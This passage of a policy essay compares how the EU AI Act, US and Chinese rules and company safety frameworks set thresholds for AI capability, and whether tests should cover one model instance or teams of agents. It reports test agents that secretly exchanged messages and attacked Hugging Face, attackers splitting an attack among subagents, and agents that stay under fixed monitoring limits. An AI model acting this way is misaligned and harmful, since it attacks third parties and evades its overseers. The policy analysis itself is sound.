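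Suppose the shop builds a team from 1,000 copies of a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. It would meet the criterion only if it used more than 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for further training. It uses none, because writing prompts, adding tools and starting copies don't change the weights. If the shop doesn't know the model's original training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, and the shop is still below it.

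Orchestration doesn't seem to meet the test, because the test concerns modifications of the model, and the guidelines deal separately with companies that build a model into a system, which may become providers of the *system*. A regulator could still argue that orchestration significantly changes the model's capabilities, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and a team can do things one copy can't. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

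The computing power used for orchestration could count toward the threshold if the agents' output were used for training. For models with systemic risk, the Commission includes the computing power used to generate private training data, even data that the trainer discards. If the shop trained its model on transcripts of the team's work, the computing power used to produce them should count as well. At two trillion operations a token, as in the estimate above, the shop would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach a third of 10²⁵, or 13 times what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. Moonshot's method of training an orchestrator by having it run subagents might add to the total in the same way. In both cases the further training triggers the rule, so a deployer that does no further training can run any number of agents without triggering it.

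The Commission expects few modifications of any kind to meet the criterion at present. The criterion doesn't apply if the original provider builds the team, because the guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider's duties continue throughout.

### What the Code of Practice requires of tests

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The chapter covers models with systemic risk, not AI systems. But its recitals say that providers should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

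Appendix 3.2 of the Code turns this into a rule about elicitation. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". The methods must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and they must also match how people are likely to use the model, including its scaffolding and tools. To work out the likely use, a provider must consider the products it plans to build. It must also consider existing products that run on similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

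Under these rules, a provider that sells a product with subagents, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, would find it hard to defend a risk assessment in which every test blocked subagents. So would a provider whose competitors' customers run large teams of agents. A cyber test limited to one copy would not match real misuse, since hackers have already split an attack among Claude subagents.

The Code doesn't set a number of agents, and "state of the art" is open to interpretation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared Appendix 3.2 with what eight companies had published about testing their flagship models. The adjustments to test-time compute it found included flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per model in weapons-related tests. Five separate attempts are a simple form of parallel search, but the copies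 don't communicate, so these results are weak evidence of how a team of agents would perform.

Elsewhere the Code lists access to other AI models, the ability to run in parallel and interactions with other AI systems among the things that can create systemic risk. The list also includes tendencies to collude with other models or to coordinate badly with them, and Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* identifies both tendencies as relevant to teams of agents.

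After release, a provider must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include access to additional tools, more computing power to run the model, and a material change in how people build it into systems. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new assessment before offering the change to customers. It isn't clear whether a new subagent tool counts as a change to the model, since the tool is part of the scaffold.

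A customer who starts 1,000 copies has no duties under the Code. The copies can matter only through the model's provider, who must monitor how people use the model and may have to reassess it. Monitoring works best when customers reach the model through the provider's own servers. A provider that has published the weights has to rely on sources such as user reports, public forums and software repositories. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for moving oversight towards the orchestration layer.

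### State, federal and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and sets thresholds for training compute and developer revenue. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, including operations used for the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

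SB 53 doesn't treat someone who assembles a team of agents from a covered model as a frontier developer, because that person hasn't trained a model. The law does cover some teams indirectly. It defines catastrophic risk partly by outcome, as a risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and it isn't limited to attacks by a single copy. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, which could include use in teams of agents.

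Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to California's law. Its deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. That provision still applied to new weights, not to new ways of running existing ones.

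The federal government has a less formal arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. An analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify or whether the testers run them with subagents. Even if they do, the government gets access before release and can only guess what teams of agents customers will build.

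China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's account of the draft mentions models, agents and computing clusters, which makes this the only instrument in the table that lists agents separately. The controls would apply to technology that leaves China, including restricted models that a company deploys abroad, but not to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or to technology already public through open-source releases. A foreign customer using a Chinese model over the internet, or anyone who had downloaded public weights, could therefore start a thousand copies without an export licence. A company might need a licence to move the software for running such a team of copies out of China.

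### Company thresholds for AI research

Among the thresholds AI companies set for their own safeguards, those for AI research are the most relevant to copies and teams, because a company can put thousands of instances to work on its own models. The versions below date from 2025, and the companies can revise them at any time.

| Policy | Threshold | Whose work or progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
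| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | One employee |
| Anthropic, same policy | Progress in one year equal to two years at the average rate of 2018 to 2024 | The leading edge of the field |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The whole research staff |
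| OpenAI, same framework, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | One agent, or the company |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable total cost | A team |
| Google DeepMind, same framework | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates because of the model's use | AI development as a whole |

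Anthropic's first threshold compares a model with one person, but the policy didn't specify how many instances the model may use to replace that person. If an orchestrator and ten subagents do an entry-level researcher's job, they have automated it as fully as one instance would. A test of a single instance could therefore fail to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's "High" level assumes many copies, because one instance can't assist every researcher at a company. Google DeepMind's threshold for a team includes a cost limit. A thousand copies count if together they cost about as much as the people they replace, so a fall in prices alone could make a model meet the threshold.

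Thresholds for rates of progress don't depend on whether a speed-up comes from one brilliant instance or a million ordinary ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the effective computing power behind the best model, which includes better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year. The threshold of two years of such progress in one would therefore be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Its weakness is that an outside tester can't measure it by running a model, because the evidence is the company's own results over months.

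Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. A company can therefore cross such a threshold without any released model having crossed it.

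The policies also differ in what makes a company test again. One trigger in Anthropic's 2025 policy was six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, so better scaffolds could lead to a new assessment of an existing model. OpenAI's framework applied to new models and to any agentic system that substantially advanced what its AI could do, including important agents used only inside the company. It also called for testing with the best scaffolds available. On this point, OpenAI's written policy covered systems more explicitly than the EU's rules for models do.

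Each of these policies binds only the company that wrote it. If a customer assembles a team of agents that could do the work of a Google research group, the customer has no obligation under Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind may restrict the customer's access, but it can't restrict access to weights that anyone can download.

### Proposals to limit AI to tools

Proposals to limit AI to tools differ on whether autonomy belongs to the model or to the system.

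*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, state how uncertain each answer is, and have no goals of its own. This limit applies to the AI's design. An ordinary scaffold, the software around the model, could still ask such an AI which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. The combined system would then act on its own even though the AI only answered questions, so a rule based on the model's design would also need to cover the scaffold.

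Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a broader scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is concerned about AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Systems strong in all three would need government approval before training and a guarantee of bounded risk before use. By default, their developers and operators would face strict, joint and several liability, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence and could claim the full damages from any one of those responsible.

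Aguirre applies the term "strong autonomy" to a system that can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or that someone could easily make able to do so. The last condition matters for copies because it covers a model that becomes autonomous once a user adds a public scaffold. A model's category can therefore change after release. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of AI without strong autonomy, but someone could publish a scaffold good enough to change that. The definition doesn't set a task length or success rate, so an official would still need a test and would have to decide how much effort counts as "easily".

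The scheme also has two limits on computing power, which don't depend on judging autonomy. One caps training at 10²⁷ operations, a total that orchestration doesn't change. The other caps running a model at 10²⁰ operations per second. This cap could restrict a team of copies, provided that regulators add up their speeds instead of measuring each copy separately.

The cap is high, however. At the two trillion operations per token assumed earlier, a copy writing 100 tokens a second uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, not counting what it reads. About 500,000 copies could write at once before reaching the cap, and OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents would have used about 2% of it. Aguirre's definition of autonomy would therefore affect such a team long before the cap did.

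## Should a legal threshold attach to one instance or to the system a deployer can assemble?

A legal threshold works best when it applies to the model as part of the strongest team of agents its provider can foresee, and to a deployed system only when someone builds well beyond what the provider tested. A threshold on one instance is easy to apply but easy to get around. Testing every deployed system would cost many small deployers more than the work they use the system for.

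Suppose a legislator has chosen a test and set a limit, such as a time horizon of 40 hours. The legislator could use any of four rules to decide whose score counts.

| Rule | Who must test | When | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one instance | The model's provider | Before release | The provider, for a missing or false test; anyone who builds a team answers only under ordinary law |
| Test the strongest team the provider can foresee, with a safety margin | The model's provider | Before release, and again when much better ways of running the model appear | The provider, for teams it should have foreseen; the builder, for the rest |
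| Test each deployed system | Whoever assembles the system | Before use, and after each material change | The same person or company |
| Cap the number of agents running together | Nobody; an inspector checks the deployer's records | While the system runs | Whoever starts the agents |

### Testing the model or testing the system

Testing one instance gives a provider the most certainty, because it tests a fixed file once and doesn't have to guess what customers will do with it. But GPT-5.5 scored 21% alone on Sourati and colleagues' data tasks and 58% in a team. Under a 50% limit on those tasks, the model would have passed, and anyone could then have built the planner that took it over the limit.

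The second rule is close to what Europe's voluntary Code of Practice already asks of providers, since the Code expects tests with scaffolding. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the Code also includes a safety margin in the decision on whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for uncertainty, for later improvements in what AI can do, and for the limits of the assessment itself. With a numerical limit, it could work as a multiplier:

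measured score × margin < limit

If the provider's best team has a time horizon of 24 hours, the model passes a 40-hour limit with a margin of 1.5 (36 hours) and fails with a margin of 2 (48 hours). The choice of margin can therefore decide the outcome, and no theory gives the right value. Regulators could estimate a suitable margin by recording how far outside teams later exceeded the provider's best score on earlier models.

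The word "foresee" also needs a limit. OpenAI knows that a team of 10,000 agents is possible because it ran one, but that run cost millions of dollars, and METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model. A workable rule would set a budget, for example by covering the strongest team that anyone could run for $1,000 a task. A thousand runs would then cost up to $1 million, which a leading company can afford but a small one may not be able to.

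The third rule has the advantage of measuring what people use. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's provider can't fully anticipate risks that appear only once the model runs with particular tools in a particular setting. In a policy brief on multi-agent systems, Nugteren proposes dividing the work according to what each party can see. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact and disclose where they haven't tested this. The companies that build and use the systems would be mainly responsible for testing them in their own settings.

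The main objection to testing the assembled system is cost. Testing one team size in the sample protocol cost up to $72,000, while the shop's whole job costs $120. Adding a subagent or a tool could count as a material change, and the shop would have to pay for testing again. Nugteren adds that the AI Act treats modifications as separate events, while an agent that learns from its interactions may change all the time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

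Governments couldn't test every deployed system themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues put the staff of the EU's AI Office at about 125 in late 2025, across all its tasks. METR employed 30 people and worked almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. If the law required a test of every deployed system, most deployers would be testing their own.

### Capping the number of agents

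*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026), published in September, proposed a legal ban on large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues that agents need a human in the loop and that a person can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Above that number, Davenport argues, no person or group could follow what the agents were doing.

The proposal followed an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By Davenport's account, OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents that were meant to work individually, but they found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them then attacked the site. The incident prompted calls for better regulation (Wright, 2026, *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by calling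 instead for the whole industry to slow down (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*).

A cap needs no capability test, so a small deployer can comply for free, and an inspector can check it without understanding the task. But Davenport doesn't say who would count the agents, what would qualify as one agent or who would be responsible for a breach, and all three questions are hard to answer.

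The Hugging Face incident shows the first difficulty. OpenAI was nominally running 1,200 separate agents, which became a group only after they had started. A cap on the number of agents that work together would therefore have allowed the test. To prevent the incident, the law would have to cap agents that *could* communicate, and OpenAI apparently didn't know that these could.

The number of agents is also a poor guide to what a person can supervise. METR's Triframe scaffold can run six instances behind every command, so a cap of nine instances would allow one such agent and forbid two, although a person would see only one stream of actions from each. The shop could easily keep within the cap by running a lead and eight subagents at a time. Its ten subagents would then need two rounds, and the job would take four hours instead of three with the same number of tokens. The cap would also have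 banned the 45-agent search for security flaws and both formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets Claude speed up its internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents built on a Chinese model, while the family's home assistant coordinates with all of them. The 18 Claudes could count as one agent because they began as identical copies, or as 18 because each has its own task and memory. Law usually counts people by their bodies, but software can copy itself, merge and disappear.

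*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a more flexible control, in which agents would trade and cooperate inside a monitored digital market. If one agent began creating new agents unusually fast, or a group took an outsized share of the computing power, the market would automatically isolate them or limit their resources. The triggers would be secret and keep changing, because agents may learn to stay just under a fixed limit. Such triggers could work for a company that runs such a market, but they would be a bad basis for a legal offence, since people have to be able to know what the law forbids.

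A fixed cap on the number of agents makes more sense where one organisation controls every machine and the danger is known in advance, as in a cybersecurity test of models that refuse fewer requests than usual. A safety rule for such tests could limit the number of agents on any shared network, whether or not the tester intends them to cooperate.

### Small open models in a user's hands

The hardest case for any rule about models is a user who downloads several small ones and combines them. If the combination can do what a much larger model does, a threshold on each small model will miss it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether small models can match a larger one this way.

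The experiments used Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the team, an orchestrator planned the work and sent pieces of it to one subagent that searched the web, one that wrote and ran code, and one that read files. The orchestrator kept short notes on each step instead of rereading the whole history. The single agents had the same tools but did everything themselves. GAIA, the benchmark behind the best-known result, has questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with step-by-step reasoning switched on in the single agent or the orchestrator.

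| Benchmark | Questions | 8-billion single agent | 8-billion team | 32-billion single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 165 | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 200 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 200 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

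On 165 GAIA questions, the small team and the large single agent each answered 38 correctly, and the small model working alone answered 36. Each score is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so these differences don't mean much. Nearly all of the small team's improvement came from giving the small model tools and letting it reason. Without tools or reasoning, the small model answered 8 questions correctly (4.8%).

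The team's lead over the small single agent was much larger on science and mathematics, but little of it came from teamwork. When the orchestrator could reason, it called its subagents only five times on the whole science benchmark and never on the mathematics one. The orchestrator's notes mattered more. When Żywot and colleagues removed them, the mathematics score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%, below the small single agent's.

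The experiment suggests that, on short tasks, a good scaffold can make a model match one four times its size. Size is therefore a weak proxy for what a user can get out of a model, which is a problem for thresholds based on training compute. By the European Commission's formula, an 8-billion-parameter model would reach 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 208 trillion tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model after about 52 trillion. But both systems failed more than three-quarters of the GAIA questions. Żywot and colleagues tested one family of models, and neither model is close to the most capable. The results don't show that a user can combine small models into something as capable as a leading one, or that such a team could do anything dangerous.

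Every model in a team like this passes under the first rule, and the team itself passes under a cap of nine because it has only four agents. Testing each deployed system would catch such a team in theory, but the duty to test would fall on a user whom the regulator may never find. Careful small firms would pay for the test while criminals skipped it.

Only the second rule requires anyone to test teams of agents before the weights are public. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains why European law tends to go the other way. One of its arguments is that responsibility should follow control. A provider that publishes its weights gives up control over what happens to the model afterwards, so the Act relaxes some of the provider's duties and shifts the burden to whoever deploys the model.

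That is fair as a rule about blame, but a threshold is meant to prevent harm. Nobody can recall published weights, so a provider's last chance to act on a test result is before release. A provider of open weights should have to use a larger margin than one that can update or withdraw its model. The data from Żywot and colleagues suggest that the margin for small models need not be very large. A regulator could also exempt models that would stay far below the limit even if a user multiplied their score several times, which would spare most small developers the expense of testing teams of agents.

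### A hosted model with a built-in orchestrator

When a company sells access to its own model together with a tool that starts subagents, it controls the weights, the scaffold and the servers. A test of one instance would leave out part of the product. Moonshot advertises a mode that uses 100 subagents, so it can hardly call a team of that size unforeseeable.

For a product like this, the second and third rules are nearly the same, because a provider that tests the strongest foreseeable team is also testing the system it sells. It can spread the cost over all its customers, so they don't each have to repeat the test. It can also retest when it raises the number of subagents, and switch the feature off if the result is bad. A cap would be easier to enforce here than anywhere else, since the host can count the instances it runs for each account, though a customer could still open a second account.

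Liability is more complicated when the customer changes the product's purpose. Suppose the shop buys a hosted team to convert orders and then uses it to rank job applicants, a high-risk use in Europe. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the AI Act as amended in 2026, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must cooperate by supplying technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers shouldn't adapt its system for high-risk uses.

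A provider therefore has a reason to write that exclusion into every contract. But under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a disclaimer in the terms of service won't keep a provider's own system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials show that a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The same principle would suit a threshold on autonomy. A provider shouldn't be able to avoid testing teams of agents by forbidding them in its terms while selling the tool that starts them.

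### Models from several companies

Many systems mix models, as Cursor's does when an expensive model plans and cheaper ones write the code. Each provider sees only its own part. Nugteren describes an experiment in which researchers combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with public weights. Together they produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either model alone, so a test of one instance would have passed both models.

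The second rule also works badly here, because there are too many combinations to test. Suppose 30 models are on the market and a team needs a planner, a worker and a checker, each of which can be any of the 30. There are 27,000 possible teams, and 2,611 of them include a given provider's model. At 1,000 runs per team, that provider would need about 2.6 million runs. Nugteren accepts that providers can't test every partner and recommends that they instead test kinds of situations, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, and coordination with a system that has other goals. A provider could also test the few combinations that its customers use most.

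The best argument for the third rule is that the company that assembles the system has to test only one team of agents. But if that team fails, the company may not be able to tell what went wrong. In research that Nugteren cites, the best AI method correctly named the agent responsible for a team's failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and were uncertain about 15 to 30% of the cases. These researchers could read the full logs, but a company that rents three models may see only what each one returns.

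A deployer can easily evade a cap on agents by splitting them across hosting companies, unless someone counts the total. If three hosts each see eight agents, all three will report that their customer is under a limit of nine, even though 24 agents are working on the same job. Only the deployer could give the full count, and it has the strongest reason to understate it.

Since the evidence about fault is so poor, the law needs someone to answer for the system as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity without first having to work out which employee was to blame. Arbel and colleagues go further and propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. Every action in its name would have to carry a secure digital certificate, so that a court could trace the action to the owners. This would help a victim find someone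 to sue, but the law would still need a test of what the agents can do.

When a mixed system has an identifiable assembler, the simplest answer is to make the assembler liable to the victim and let it recover money from a model provider that concealed a known fault. This still leaves gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies that supply the tools agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, which relies mainly on contracts to cover them.

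### Could general ability first appear in a network?

Tomašev and colleagues give a deeper reason to doubt that testing individual agents is enough. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform any task that humans routinely perform, could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. Most safety work assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one system that its developer can test.

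Their argument starts from the uneven skills of current models, which can solve very hard problems but fail at easy ones. Agents with different tools and scaffolds fail in different places, so one can cover for another. Cost also favors combining agents, because businesses often prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general model. Shared technical standards now let agents from different companies find one another and exchange work. If these trends continue, a network could eventually route every part of a job to an agent that can do it, giving the network an ability that no single agent has. This could happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might go unnoticed, because no single test would record it.

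As an example, they describe a report on a company's finances. One agent finds news and filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and an orchestrator writes the summary. No single agent in the example can produce the report, partly because each has only some of the tools. One agent with all of them might manage, since the small single agent nearly matched the small team on GAIA. But the example has some support, because Kim and colleagues' finance teams did far better than a single agent even though they had no extra tools.

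The first step of the argument is weaker than it was. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, but by May 2026 METR had measured horizons above 16 hours. As single models improve, a network has fewer gaps in their abilities to fill. Sourati and colleagues found that orchestration lowered the accuracy of the three strongest models they tested. A single model may therefore become general before any network of weaker ones does.

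Networks of agents also waste much of their members' ability. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, groups usually chose wrongly even though their members had all the facts between them. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) reports research by NTT Research and Harvard University in which groups of agents worked best within a certain range of sizes. Larger groups could, depending on the task, split into rival camps that interpreted the same evidence differently.

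Another objection is that if planning limits what a team can do, a network of narrow agents may need one member with broad judgment to divide up an unfamiliar job, and that member might already be close to general. Żywot and colleagues found that the size of the subagents barely affected their team's GAIA score, while switching on the orchestrator's reasoning raised it from 12.7% to 23.0%. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents could instead find and hire one another without a central planner. This is speculative, and they say their framework concerns a future network, not today's.

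To justify applying a legal threshold to the system, it is enough that a team can cross a particular limit that no member would cross alone, even if the whole hypothesis isn't true. This has already happened on some benchmarks. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same problem as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

The patchwork argument does expose a situation that none of the four rules covers, because they all assume that some provider or deployer decided to build the system. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) considers agents that belong to different people and routinely interact to agree prices or make bookings. Nobody assembled the group, so nobody had a duty to test it, and anyone it harms may find that no one has the authority to put things right. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose is an attempt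 to create such an authority. To take part, each agent, including any created by another agent, would need a digital identity tied to its legal owner.

### When the duty should pass to the builder

A rule that places responsibility first on the provider and sometimes moves it to the builder must make clear when it moves. Europe's experience with modified models shows the risk of leaving this unclear. Teichmann describes the threshold at which a company that adapts a model becomes its provider as a grey area, and considers further guidance urgent.

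The provider could avoid the same confusion by publishing the conditions it tested: the largest team, the tokens and money it allowed for each task, the kinds of tools, and any other companies' models it included. A deployer whose system stayed within those conditions could rely on the provider's result without running its own test. Other deployers would have to test their systems before using them and would be liable for the harm they caused.

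If a provider had tested teams of 64 agents with $1,000 a task, the shop's 11 agents and $120 would fall well within the tested range. A company that wanted to run 1,000 copies for a week would fall outside it, but could probably afford a test. Most small deployers would know before they started that they would never have to hire a tester.

A threshold based only on money and team size isn't enough, because the danger also depends on what an agent can access. Nugteren discusses a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues for a "Risk Jump", in which any system with a high degree of autonomy would automatically become high-risk, whatever its purpose. Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration but warns against treating autonomy as a yes-or-no property. An agent that can only query a search engine is very different from one with access to financial systems. A test of a team of agents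 with a search tool therefore shouldn't cover a deployer who connects the same team to a bank.

Providers would be tempted to test very little, because customers who went beyond the tested conditions would have to pay for further testing. A company that published a result for one agent with a $10 budget would shift that cost to almost every customer. The duty to test the strongest foreseeable team of agents prevents this by setting a minimum that the provider can't reduce by choosing narrow conditions, so a provider that sells subagents has to test with them.

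Deployers would be tempted to split their systems to stay under a threshold. With a limit of 64 agents, a company could run 20 teams of 50 and call each one a separate system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this kind of evasion for high-risk uses. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Nugteren adds that this expressly covers linked agents, but only when they serve one of the high-risk purposes listed in the EU AI Act. It doesn't cover agents under separate control whose interactions create a danger that none of their owners intended.

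A legal threshold on autonomy could add up all the agents and spending that contribute to the same result, including earlier runs whose notes the agents can read. Twenty teams of 50 agents would count as 1,000 agents if they were working on one program, and as 20 separate teams if they were doing unrelated jobs for 20 customers. Courts would still have to settle some cases, such as whether two companies' agents that write to the same public database are producing one result or two. A single-instance test would avoid that uncertainty, but a deployer could get around it by starting another copy.
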